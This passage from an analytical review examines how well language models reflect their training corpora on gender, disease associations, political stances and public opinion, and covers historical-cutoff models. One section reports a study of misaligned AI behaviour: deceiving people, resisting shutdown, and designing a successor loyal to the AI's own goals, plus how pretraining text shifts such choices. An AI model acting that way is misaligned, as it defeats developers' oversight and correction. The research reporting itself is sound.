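Fitting the calibration line to all 22 sectors gives an a of about −0.15 and a b of about 1.37, with a correlation of 0.96 on the logit scale. So the model preserved the order of the sectors very well, and most of its error was amplification. If a similar model with a secret corpus wrote 10 percent of its engineers as women, the line would imply a corpus share of about 18 percent.

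The line is least reliable above 50 percent, because so few sectors lean female. Cleaning became slightly more female in the model's output, as expected under amplification, but personal care became less female. These figures could also fit a model that simply favors men, most strongly in manual work.

Sampling may account for part of the stretch. Three of the four settings favor common words over rare ones, and a temperature of 0.7 alone can produce a b of 1.43. Settings and prompts together explained only 2.2 percent of the variation in women's share for the base model, and Thaler and colleagues conclude that they hardly matter. But most of that variation presumably comes from differences between occupations. If the shares have a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure), 2.2 percent of the variation would still mean typical differences of 3 points between settings and prompts.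 That is too small to explain all of the average change of 8.5 points, but large enough to matter.

Discarding texts that mention both genders could matter more. Suppose women are 25 percent of the people in some text, and each passage mentions two people whose genders are independent. Both are men in 56.25 percent of passages, both are women in 6.25 percent, and the rest are mixed. Without the mixed passages, women's share is 6.25 / 62.5, or 10 percent. Discarding them doubles the distance from an even split on the logit scale, so it would produce a b of 2 even if the model amplified nothing. The effect grows with the number of people in a passage. Thaler and colleagues searched the corpus sentence by sentence, but they designed their prompts to produce long responses. If the responses mention more people than a sentence does, discarding mixed texts makes the model look more stereotyped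 than its corpus. Splitting the responses into sentences before counting would test this.

Other errors work in the opposite direction. The list of occupations includes "model", "driver" and "principal", which often mean something else on the web. A "he" in a sentence about a printer driver is not evidence about people who drive for a living. Counting such sentences pulls the corpus shares of different occupations closer together and flattens the calibration line. The model's output has fewer of these errors because prompts such as "Outside of work, the driver" mostly rule out the other meanings.

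The base model probably does amplify gender bias, since its output was more male than Dolma in nearly every sector, and by a wide margin in several. The size of the effect is much less certain, so a b of 1.37 should not serve as a correction for other models until someone repeats the count with matching units of text.

Work on image models also suggests that simple counts explain much, but not all, of a model's bias. Girrbach (2026), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labeled the people in a large public set of captioned images. Counts of how often attributes appeared together in the data accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the gender bias in CLIP, which matches images with text, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images.

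### Diseases and demographic groups

*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024), a study of diseases, gives a much less favorable picture of base models as measuring instruments. The researchers used Pythia and Mamba, two families of models trained only on the Pile. They counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared within 50, 100 or 250 tokens of words for six racial or ethnic groups and three genders. They then put each disease and group into ten sentence templates, such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America", and averaged the model's scores for the sentences. For each disease, the corpus counts gave one ranking of the groups and the model's scores gave another.

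The paper claims in its list of contributions that the differences in the data match the models' scores, whatever the size and design of the model. However, its results section describes agreement on the top-ranked racial group as "generally poor", and the detailed findings support that description. White came first in the Pile for 87 of the 89 diseases, while the models often put Black first. Indigenous people came second to last in the Pile for 86 diseases, while the models put Hispanic people in that position for almost every disease. Pacific Islanders came last in both rankings.

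For gender, men ranked first in the Pile for 59 diseases, and larger models matched the corpus less often than smaller ones. Larger models also moved away from word counts on the colors of bananas and other objects, but in that case they moved closer to human judgments. For diseases, the rankings from models of every size had almost no correlation with official US figures on who has each disease. They usually followed the Pile somewhat more closely than those figures, especially for gender.

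The counts are part of the problem, because "white" and "black" are colors as well as racial terms, and medical text often mentions white blood cells. Chen and colleagues tried software that distinguishes the meanings, but it was too slow for the whole Pile, so they did not separate them. Their main results use a 250-token window, which makes the problem worse because a paragraph about diabetes may include a white blood cell count but not the patient's race. The reference counts for these two groups are therefore too high by an unknown amount. "Hispanic" and "Pacific Islander" have no such second meaning, so the error also changes the order of the groups.

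Ranking the groups hides most of the information the counts contain about particular diseases. In the raw numbers Chen and colleagues publish for 15 diseases, White is always first and Black second, which probably reflects how common the two words are in general. The ratio of mentions of "white" and its variants to mentions of "Black" and its variants is 2.2 for coronary artery disease but only 1.25 for mental illness, a large difference that a ranking can't show. A model that put White first for every disease would match the Pile on 87 of 89 diseases without revealing anything about any of them.

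The models' rankings seem to have the same problem. If Hispanic people come second from the bottom for almost every disease, the ranking depends more on the word for the group and the template than on the disease. In an extreme case, Llama 3, a Meta model trained on other data, ranked Asian people and women first for all 15 diseases in the published table. The 89 diseases therefore provide far fewer than 89 independent tests of whether a model reflects its corpus.

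Gender is difficult to compare because the counts are nearly tied. Diabetes appears near male words 407,680 times and near female words 398,821 times. Male mentions make up between 47 and 57 percent of the combined male and female mentions for 14 of the 15 diseases, and 63 percent for COVID-19. A model that was wrong by only a few points would often put the wrong gender first, so the match would look poor even though the error was small.

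A fairer comparison would adjust both the corpus counts and the model scores for how common each group's name is overall. A researcher could divide the count for each group and disease by the group's average count over all diseases, and subtract the group's average score from each of its model scores. The researcher could then check whether the corpus associates asthma, for example, with Black patients more strongly than it associates other diseases with them, and whether the model does too.

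Even then, the sentence and the count would measure different things. Saying that patients are "usually" Black means that most of them are, whereas the count includes words within 250 tokens of each other even if they are unrelated. Writers may also mention race more often when a disease is unusually common in a minority, so "usually Black" could be a more familiar phrase than "usually white" even in text that mostly concerns white patients. Chen and colleagues found reasonable agreement among their ten templates, with an average Kendall's tau between 0.41 and 0.92 depending on the model. The result therefore doesn't depend on one odd sentence, but all ten templates make the same kind of claim.

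### A model that seems to contradict its corpus

Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, reports that the differences between groups in ClinicalBERT's output usually don't match the direction of those in its training text. A model that learns imbalances from its text should at least get their direction right. ClinicalBERT fills in a hidden word from the text on both sides instead of continuing a text, so it isn't strictly a base model. Its developers made it by training BERT further on MIMIC-III, a collection of notes on more than 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital.

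Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted descriptions such as "Black female" or "Hispanic male", and measured how the probabilities of certain words differed from those with "white male". In one sentence, a patient became [hidden word] when staff tried to reposition them. The words tested included "agitated", "refused" and "agreed". Soetan then checked whether each word was more or less frequent in the notes on patients of the race described than in the notes on white patients.

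Model output and corpus counts differed in direction in 21 of 32 statistically significant findings. "Refused" occurred 15.4 times per 10,000 tokens in notes on Black patients and 7.8 in notes on white patients, but the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for white men. Soetan concludes that the bias comes mainly from amplification within the model, not from the training data.

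This result is too weak to show that the model systematically reverses what the notes contain. If the model's directions were unrelated to the corpus, about half would disagree with it by chance, and a split at least as uneven as 21 to 11 would occur about 11 percent of the time. The result is therefore compatible with no relationship, which would still be a problem for anyone who wants to measure a corpus with this model.

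The paper's tables list only 17 significant findings, not 32. One of them concerns white women, for whom the table of word frequencies has no separate figure. Of the other 16, 13 disagree with the corpus, which would happen by chance only about 2 percent of the time if the findings were independent. However, Black men and Black women share the same corpus frequency for each word, so some findings are linked. Counting each combination of word and race once leaves 9 disagreements out of 11, and the probability rises to about 7 percent. Nearly all the listed words were also more frequent in notes on Black patients, so a model that generally gave these words less probability after "Black" would disagree with the corpus on many of them at once.

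Some of the corpus frequencies are based on very little text. All the rates for Hispanic patients are multiples of 4.17 per 10,000 tokens, which suggests that each occurrence adds 4.17 and that "agitated", with a rate of 4.17, occurred only once in their notes. The paper treats the word as less frequent for Hispanic patients than for white patients, whose rate is 4.38, but a second occurrence would have made it nearly twice as frequent for Hispanic patients. The rates for Asian patients are likewise multiples of 4.76. One table shows "compliance" as more frequent for Black patients than for white patients, but figures in an appendix show the reverse.

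Soetan reports that all 17 findings remained significant after a correction for multiple testing, but some have p-values of 0.050. A p-value that high can pass the correction he used only if those 17 findings were the only tests. The words and groups in the study allow for more than a hundred comparisons, of which five or six would look significant by chance.

The most serious problem is that the count and the probe define race differently, which a larger sample would not solve. Soetan sorted the notes by the race in each patient's hospital record, but the model saw only the text of the notes. If a nurse wrote that a Black patient refused medication but didn't mention race, the sentence counts toward the frequency for Black patients, yet the model can't learn anything about the word "Black" from it. The relevant count would be how often "refused" appears in notes whose text describes the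 patient as Black. Soetan acknowledges that the inserted descriptions may be rare in the notes and that the frequencies ignore the word's context.

The differences may also come from BERT's original training on general text. If the hospital notes taught the model little about "Black male", its associations could still reflect the books and encyclopedia articles it was trained on first. Calling this amplification by the model would be a mistake, because the imbalance would come from training data that the study did not count. Amplification also does not describe cases where the model's associations reverse the direction of the imbalance in the corpus.

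### Post-training and the share of women

Post-training caused large changes in gender readings, in the same direction, in three of the four studies. In OLMo 7B, tuning on example answers raised women's share to 10.5 points above Dolma, and further tuning on preferences raised it to 27.1 points above. Part of the difference from the base model may come from the prompts, since Thaler and colleagues asked the post-trained models to describe "a specific person". But both post-trained models received the same questions, so the prompts can't explain the gap between them.

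In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 through every stage of training. They prompted it for short stories about someone with a given occupation, with or without a university education, and had another model judge whether the main character was a man or a woman. They collected 9,600 stories about 15 occupations, at four temperatures from 0.2 to 1. On stories whose prompts had stated the character's gender, the judging model agreed with the prompt 90.5 percent of the time.

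They report the effect of each stage as an odds ratio. The odds of a woman are the probability of a woman divided by the probability of a man, and the odds ratio is the odds after a stage divided by the base model's odds. The last two columns show the result of applying the ratios to two invented base shares.

| After tuning on | Odds ratio (95% interval) | If the base share is 20% | If the base share is 50% |
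|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 2.31 (1.72 to 3.11) | 37% | 70% |
| Preferences | 2.77 (1.65 to 4.65) | 41% | 73% |
| Rewards for correct solutions | 3.14 (2.14 to 4.62) | 44% | 76% |

All three intervals lie well above 1, so post-training clearly raised the share. Gadhia and colleagues also emphasize that each stage raised it further, but that claim is weaker because the intervals overlap almost completely and the first stage accounts for most of the change.

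Chen and colleagues saw the same shift in Llama 2, an older Meta model. With English templates, every post-trained version of the largest model ranked women above men for more diseases than the base version did. All of them also ranked Black people first less often. Since the training data and the task were different, the shift towards women is probably not specific to the Allen Institute's models.

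The reason is still unclear. Gadhia and colleagues examined the 2.1 million examples in Olmo 3's first tuning stage and found 7.7 percent more female words than male ones, a difference they consider too small to explain the effect. Most mentions of occupations in these examples were male. But they judged the gender of those mentions from the users' requests, while this kind of tuning usually trains a model only on the answers. The answers could contain many more women than the requests, and counting the occupations in them would show whether they do. They did not count the preference data used in the second stage.

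Post-training also preserves much of the order of occupations. Averaged over all stages of Olmo 3, the odds of a woman were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist. A researcher with access only to a chatbot could therefore still learn something about which occupations its training corpus presents as more female.

Estimating the actual shares would be much harder, because the shift from corpus to model varies between occupations. By the same sector method as before, women's share in architecture and engineering rose from 19 percent in Dolma to 70 percent in the preference-tuned version of OLMo 7B, while their share in construction rose only from 13 to 23 percent. On the logit scale, the first shift is more than three times the second, so subtracting one constant from every reading would not recover the corpus shares.

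When the prompt stated the character's gender, every post-trained version of Olmo 3 wrote more varied stories about men than the base model did, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For women, variety rose by only 0.27 standard deviations after the first stage of post-training, and the later versions did not differ clearly from the base model. A chatbot may thus feature women more often than its corpus does, but with less variety in what happens to them than if it treated men and women equally.

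### Why the results differ

The four studies all compare a model with a reference, but they use different quantities on both sides.

| Study | Reference | Reading from the model | What they compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaler and colleagues | Gendered words in sentences that name an occupation | Gendered words in sampled continuations | Women's share |
| Chen and colleagues | Words for diseases and groups within 250 tokens | Scores for sentences that say who usually has a disease | Order of the groups |
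| Soetan | Word frequencies in notes, by the patient's recorded race | Probability of a hidden word after a description of the patient | Direction of the difference |
| Gadhia and colleagues | US employment figures | Gender of the main character in sampled stories | Women's share |

Agreement was best where the corpus and the model output were measured in the most similar way. Thaler and colleagues looked for gendered words near an occupation in both, and found a strong correlation. Chen and colleagues compared mentions with claims, and Soetan compared hospital records with descriptions in a sentence. Their poor results may therefore reflect these mismatched measures as much as any failure of the models to learn their corpora. This explanation is plausible but not established, because only one study used closely matched measures.

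The results for the two base models from the Allen Institute conflict most sharply. OLMo 7B wrote about women less often than its corpus did, and less often than their share of the US workforce would suggest. The base version of Olmo 3 made the main character a woman more often than employment figures would suggest for nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues screened before choosing their 15. They did not run counts on Olmo 3's pretraining corpus, so their results don't show whether the model amplified, reduced or reproduced the imbalance in that corpus.

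The different prompts may explain this. Thaler and colleagues gave the base model the beginning of an ordinary sentence. Gadhia and colleagues gave it a paragraph introducing a personal narrative, with a promise to "fill in any missing details" such as name, gender and ethnicity. Text of that kind is more likely to come from a writing exercise or a chatbot's training examples than from a news report or a company website, and women may be more common in it. Details in the prompt did affect the results. Across all stages, giving the character a university education doubled the odds that the character was a woman, which is nearly as large an effect as that of the first stage of post-training.

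Temperature probably contributed too. Gadhia and colleagues combined results from four temperatures, only one of which was 1, the appropriate setting. In their results, the odds of a woman fell by a factor of 0.71 for each standard deviation of temperature, so raising the temperature from the average of 0.6 to 1 would multiply the odds by about 0.63. If this applies to the base model, a 60 percent share across all four temperatures would correspond to about 48 percent at a temperature of 1.

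The studies also identify gender differently. Thaler and colleagues would have discarded a continuation about "Maria" with none of the gendered words on their lists, while Gadhia and colleagues' judging model could use the name and could also recognize first-person stories. In the test with stated genders, 15.9 percent of the stories were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns.

The most interesting difference may be the training data. Much of the synthetic text in Olmo 3's mid-training presumably came from post-trained models. If those models favor women in stories, as the post-trained versions of OLMo 7B and Olmo 3 do, the base model could have learned the preference from that text, without any post-training of its own. Its output would then accurately reflect its training data but be a poor measure of what people write on the web.

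Researchers could separate these explanations with little work. They could give both sets of prompts to both base models at a temperature of 1 and identify gender the same way throughout. Testing Olmo 3's checkpoint from before mid-training would show whether the women in its output come from the synthetic text, and counting occupations in each part of its training mix would provide the missing reference counts.

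## Political opinions and other beliefs: documents compared with models

No single word marks an opinion, so comparing the opinions in a corpus with those in a model requires a classifier for the documents and a set of questions for the model. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) uses both to study politics. The 2026 revision covers three base models trained on different data: the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Falcon2 11B from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, and Pythia 12B.

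### Political leaning in four corpora

Ceron and colleagues drew uniform random samples from four corpora. Dolma 3 is the mix for Olmo 3's main training stage, and Dolmino 3 is its mid-training mix. RefinedWeb is a filtered web crawl used to train Falcon2, and the fourth corpus is a deduplicated copy of The Pile used to train Pythia. After excluding code, mathematics and non-English text, they had 473,837 documents from Dolma 3 and between 174,000 and 195,000 from each of the others.

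Two language models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, labeled every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. A document counted as partisan if either model labeled it left- or right-leaning. If one label was left-leaning and the other right-leaning, Gemma's was used.

| Corpus | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio of left to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
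| RefinedWeb | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |

The samples are so large that chance hardly affects these ratios, but classifier errors might. On 2,923 news articles labeled by people, the classifier found 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones. Its left-leaning and right-leaning labels were each correct about four times in five. If the same rates held for Dolma 3, the true ratio would be about 2.3.

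The classifier's error rates on news articles probably don't hold for Dolma 3, because most web pages are not news. The classifier gave a partisan label to 14 percent of the neutral articles. At that rate, it would have labeled twice as many neutral pages partisan as the total number of documents it labeled partisan in Dolma 3, so it must make this mistake less often on recipes and product pages. Even a rate of 2 percent would account for nearly a third of the documents labeled partisan. Ceron and colleagues did not measure this rate on web text, because their second test set, 145 documents from Dolma, contained no neutral ones. If the mistakes were evenly divided between left and right, the true ratio between the two would be further from 1 than the table shows.

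A check of the documents' sources showed that left-leaning news outlets supplied 1.09 percent of Dolma 3 and right-leaning outlets 0.20 percent, a ratio of more than five. This supports the direction of the imbalance but not its size, because the check labels a whole newspaper by its partisan articles, however few they are, and 74 of the 94 outlets on the list counted as left-leaning.

An overall ratio is also a poor reference for any particular question. Left-leaning and right-leaning documents both discussed the federal government, climate change and China, but gun laws, taxes and Christianity were more prominent in right-leaning documents, and minority rights and affordable housing in left-leaning ones. A model's writing about guns presumably depends more on text about guns than on the politics of the whole corpus.

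### Stances on eight policy issues

Ceron and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judge whether the partisan documents supported or opposed eight policies. Four are positions of the left: expanded welfare, open foreign policy, environmental protection and a liberal society. The other four are positions of the right: free-market economics, budget restraint, law and order, and restrictive migration policy. The score for each policy is

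stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

In The Pile, 1,061 sampled documents supported environmental protection and 313 opposed it, which gives a score of 0.54 when the difference is divided by the total. For free-market economics, 611 documents were in support and 1,680 were opposed, a score of −0.47. On 200 documents labeled by hand, GPT-5.4 mini had an average precision of 78 percent and found 84 percent of the stances. The two people who labeled these documents also often disagreed with each other, most often about budget restraint.

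The models responded to 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, including one in favor of free childcare on at least three days a week. The researchers combined six wordings of each statement with 12 sets of instructions and sampled 30 answers to each combination at a temperature of 1, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement and about half a million per model. They then averaged each model's answers on each policy to get a score from −1 to 1, and correlated it with the score for the model's training data.

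| Model | Compared with | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Falcon2, base | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia, base | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |
| Olmo 3, tuned on example answers | The example answers | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, also tuned on preferences | The preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
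| Olmo 3, final version | The preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |

The paper's main result, a correlation of 0.88 between training data and models, is the average of all seven rows. Three of those rows compare a tuned model with its tuning data, so they don't measure how well a base model reflects a pretraining corpus. The average for the three base models, counting Olmo 3 once, is about 0.82.

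Pythia did not fit the pattern, as its correlation could easily have arisen by chance. It also showed no statistically significant stance on four of the eight policies. Ceron and colleagues attribute this to its many invalid answers. That is plausible for a 2023 model that often doesn't answer questions at all, but anyone probing a secret corpus through a similar model would have the same problem.

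### How much eight policies can show

Each correlation is based on eight points, although Ceron and colleagues call most of their intervals tight. For Falcon2, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98. At 0.46, the corpus would account for about a fifth of the variation in the model's stances.

A high correlation is also easy to get when half the policies belong to the left and half to the right. A model that took the left's side with equal strength on every policy would contain no information about which policies the corpus favors most. Yet by the published counts, its scores would correlate at 0.91 with RefinedWeb and 0.90 with The Pile, slightly higher than Falcon2's correlation and much higher than Pythia's. So these correlations show that the corpora and the models both lean left, but they are weak evidence that a model reflects how strongly its corpus leans on each issue.

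Reversing the signs for the four right-wing policies before computing the correlation would fix this, because every score would then measure how far the text leans left. On this scale, RefinedWeb's scores range from 0.09 for migration to 0.59 for the environment. Ceron and colleagues do not report such a correlation, but they note that the data and most of the models had a weak stance on law and order, which suggests that the models learned something about individual issues. Pythia was the only model that slightly favored restrictive migration policy, and The Pile is almost evenly divided on it. But Pythia was undecided about budget restraint, which The Pile clearly opposes.

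Even this test could not show that a different corpus produces a different reading, because the corpora are so alike. Their stances correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, and those of RefinedWeb and The Pile at 0.997. Falcon2's stances must therefore correlate with The Pile's at between 0.84 and 0.91, even though it was not trained on The Pile. The few differences between the corpora don't support the method either. The Pile has the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents, but Pythia, which was trained on it, had the least consistent left-wing stances. The three models differ so much in quality that this is hardly evidence against the method.

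The statements and the text also come from different political cultures. The classifier's instructions defined left and right with American examples, such as "death tax" and "pro-choice", and the documents were all in English. The statements concern European policies that American text may never mention. A model could still apply its general leaning to these policies, and averaging over many statements helps, but the mismatch makes it harder to interpret a disagreement between text and model on any one policy.

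Finally, the models' stances may be too weak, an error that correlation does not detect. Ceron and colleagues attribute base models' weak stances to their difficulty in following instructions. Irrelevant answers pull a score towards zero, so the slope of a calibration line could be below 1. That would be the opposite of the amplification Thaler and colleagues found for gender.

Xu and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with more data points in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* They used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. They searched five corpora for documents about each case and used Llama 3 70B to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly each document supported the Court's decision. These ratings correlated at 0.68 with a human reader's. They then prompted eight models for opinions on the cases, 30 times per case.

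Two tuned versions of OLMo 7B correlated with Dolma at 0.57 and 0.63. With 32 cases, the second figure has an interval of about 0.36 to 0.80, so there is clearly some relationship, though Dolma accounts for less than half the variation. But the corpora again resembled each other, and six of the eight models, including GPT-4o, correlated significantly with Dolma and two other corpora, whatever their developers had trained them on. All eight models had also been post-trained. Xu and colleagues assume that this changes opinions only slightly, but in OLMo 7B post-training changed the share of women by tens of percentage points.

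### Experiments that change the share of a belief

Researchers can avoid the problem of similar corpora by changing the training text. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, further trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a model that fills in hidden words, on six collections of text. There was a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning collection from news sites, and another three from the discussion site Reddit. Each Reddit collection contained 800,000 to 950,000 posts, or roughly 33 to 47 million tokens.

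They scored the models before and after training with the Political Compass, a test of 62 statements with a social and an economic scale, each from −10 to 10. The models generally moved toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The largest shift was in RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were small. On average, the Reddit collections moved RoBERTa by 1.60 points on the social scale and 0.90 on the economic scale, and the news collections moved it by 0.64 and 0.61. Some of this movement may come from the scoring, which sorts each response into one of four levels of agreement, so a slight change in probability can turn "disagree" into "agree".

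Feng and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on more partisan text, with more passes through it. Its economic score stayed near the center, and its social score changed somewhat but never approached either extreme. The text affected the direction of the shift, but adding more did not keep making the shift larger. A researcher could not have told from the final score alone whether the model had been trained on a moderate or a large amount of partisan text.

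*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), a more recent paper, describes further training of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on matched political text from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. In simulated debates, the original model more readily adopted the positions of left-wing users. Training on Wikipedia preserved this pattern, but training on Grokipedia reversed it, making the model most receptive to the radical right. Because only the text differed, the experiment provides evidence of the text's effect that Ceron's design cannot. However, it still shows only the direction of that effect, and only for a model trained on the political text last.

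### More or less text about misaligned AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied, from the start of training, the belief that AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend, for example by deceiving people or resisting shutdown. The researchers compared four base models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of terms to remove most discussion of AI, which affected 9.3 percent of the main training data, and replaced it with other text. The remaining two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents, such as news stories and film plots, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

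The researchers tested the models with questions that described a situation to an AI assistant and offered it one aligned and one misaligned action. In one example, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the assistant's own. The synthetic documents covered situations from 2,671 of the questions, and another 1,503 questions had no matching documents.

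| Training text | Misaligned choices, matching questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| 1% added on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| 1% added on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The text clearly affected the models, but the percentages do not change as they would if they measured a share of it. Suppose 45 percent of the relevant passages in the ordinary text depicted misaligned AI, and the model simply reproduced that share. For the added documents on aligned AI to lower the figure to 9 percent, they would have to outnumber the existing passages four to one. Adding equally many documents on misaligned AI should then have raised the figure to 89 percent, but it rose only to 51 percent.

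The model trained on little text about AI still chose the misaligned action in 31 percent of cases, so the reading does not fall to zero when a belief is absent from the corpus. A high reading is also hard to interpret. Guessing between two options gives 50 percent, so a model that had learned nothing about what AI systems do could score the same as one whose corpus was evenly divided.

Tice and colleagues note that their documents on aligned AI often describe a system that considers the harmful action and rejects it. A model may learn more from one such document than from the absence of bad examples. Alternatively, the web may already contain so many stories about dangerous AI that more add little, while stories about AI behaving well under pressure are scarce. Testing a finer series of doses, such as 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3 percent, would help distinguish the two explanations. The researchers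 trained each model only once because of the cost, and their error bars reflect only differences between prompts. The six-point rise could therefore reflect variation between training runs, but the 36-point fall is far too large for that to be likely.

The timing of the synthetic documents mattered as well as their quantity. About half a billion tokens added only during mid-training or just after it changed the base models' choices more than 5.5 billion tokens spread over the whole of training.

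Post-training then changed the ranking of the models. After identical tuning, the model trained on extra text about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. A researcher who saw only the tuned models would have concluded that the first model's corpus contained less text about misaligned AI.

In Krestnikov's experiments with mathematics problems, by contrast, probabilities closely followed a consistent false rule's share of the training text, but the test had the same form as that text. Tice and colleagues' models had to apply what they had learned from news stories and film plots to a multiple-choice question about themselves. This difference may explain why their response was so uneven, and it suggests that researchers should measure a belief with sentences like the ones people use to express it.

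### From text to public opinion

Even a perfect measurement of the stances in a corpus would not give the share of people who hold them, because some people write far more than others. Suppose 300 people in a town of 1,000 favor a new road and write ten posts each, while the 700 opponents write one each. Supporters then account for 3,000 of the 3,700 posts, or 81 percent, although they are 30 percent of the town. In general,

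share of people = (t / a) / (t / a + (1 − t) / b)

In this formula, t is the share of posts in favor, a is the average number of posts per supporter, and b is the average per opponent. Both averages include people who write nothing. With t = 0.81, a = 10 and b = 1, the formula again gives 30 percent. But a and b are rarely known, and they differ from issue to issue. Developers then filter out some pages and repeat others, and a corpus mixes countries and decades, so it may not represent any population a pollster could survey.

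The Supreme Court study found a large gap between the documents and public opinion on *Jones v. Mississippi*, which made it easier to sentence juvenile offenders to life without parole. In a survey, 29 percent of Americans agreed with the decision, but the 150 documents from Dolma had an average rating of 4.01 out of 5, close to strong support. Part of the gap may come from the search terms, which included "juvenile" and "criminal" and could have retrieved ordinary crime reports. Across all the cases, the opinions in the corpora were more similar to each other than to those of the respondents, and most of the models showed no significant correlation with public opinion.

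Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models with the US public, using 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They compared the probability a model gave each answer with the proportion of people who chose it. For a question with two answers, their measure of agreement is 1 minus the difference between the two figures. For longer scales, it also accounts for how far apart the answers are.

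Each of the 60 demographic groups in the study was closer in opinion to the public as a whole than any model was. Most models agreed with the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. The four base models were closest to moderate, lower-income, and Protestant or Catholic people, while OpenAI's tuned models were closest to liberal, educated people with high incomes. All the models represented people over 65 and widowed people poorly.

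The measure does not show that moderates with low incomes write most of the web. If the public is split 60 to 40, a model that gives each answer 50 percent, perhaps because its answers do not depend on the question, scores 0.90. Such a model would score highest for whichever group has the most evenly divided opinions. This effect may explain why ada, the smallest of the base models, agreed better than the other three with every ideological and income group. The differences between groups were also small. Ada scored 0.82 for moderates and 0.79 for people who are very liberal.

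Tuned models have the opposite fault of understating how much people differ. Santurkar and colleagues found that one of OpenAI's tuned models typically gave more than 99 percent of the probability to a single answer, even on questions that divide the public. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used economic games and a personality survey and found that newer models still tend to understate these differences.

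Text can predict opinion better when researchers know who reads it. *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion* (2023) describes models that were further trained on particular news media and then answered survey questions on public health and the economy. Their answers partly predicted those of people who followed the same media, even after the researchers accounted for demographics. This comparison was possible because the surveys recorded what each respondent read or watched. A general web corpus has no such record, so the stances in it reflect what people have published, and estimating what they believe still requires a survey.

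## Models trained only on texts from the past

Some researchers now train base models from scratch on text published up to a fixed date, then question them about the beliefs of the time. This lets them study periods before the 1930s, when opinion polls began. Researchers had already used word embeddings to track stereotypes decade by decade, but a language model can respond to whole sentences. These models are also useful for testing how well probing works. The text is mostly out of copyright and chatbots wrote none of it, so researchers can publish the corpus and check the model's answers against it.

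*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which was trained almost entirely on books from Harvard's library. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes training on a wider mix that includes newspapers, patents and case law. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) presents a model of classical Chinese, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) presents three models of Polish, trained mainly on periodicals.

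| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English | 1913 |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English | 1930 |
| Lüshi-1840 | 983 million | 1.28 billion characters of Chinese | 1840 |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 47 to 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens of Polish | 1918 |

Levine and his coauthors also trained a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design and amount of computation, on modern web pages. Any difference between the two models' readings must therefore come from the text. The twin did better on standard tests, though removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved its lead. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor scanning explains part of the remaining gap. In their experiments, a model trained on machine-read copies of old texts achieved only 30 percent of the performance of one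 trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning of the machine-read text raised this to 70 percent.

### What gets past the date

Library catalogues supply most of the texts' dates, and even a correct catalogue date can be misleading. TypewriterLM contained information about a few events after 1913. Luo and colleagues traced two of them, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to volumes of long-running serials. For a serial, the catalogue may give the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can carry a date before 1913.

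Scanned copies of old books also contain newer material, such as introductions, footnotes, library stamps and notices from the company that scanned them. *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) describes a model trained on 136,302 mostly British documents from 1800 to 1875. According to Luo and colleagues, a model from the same project still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

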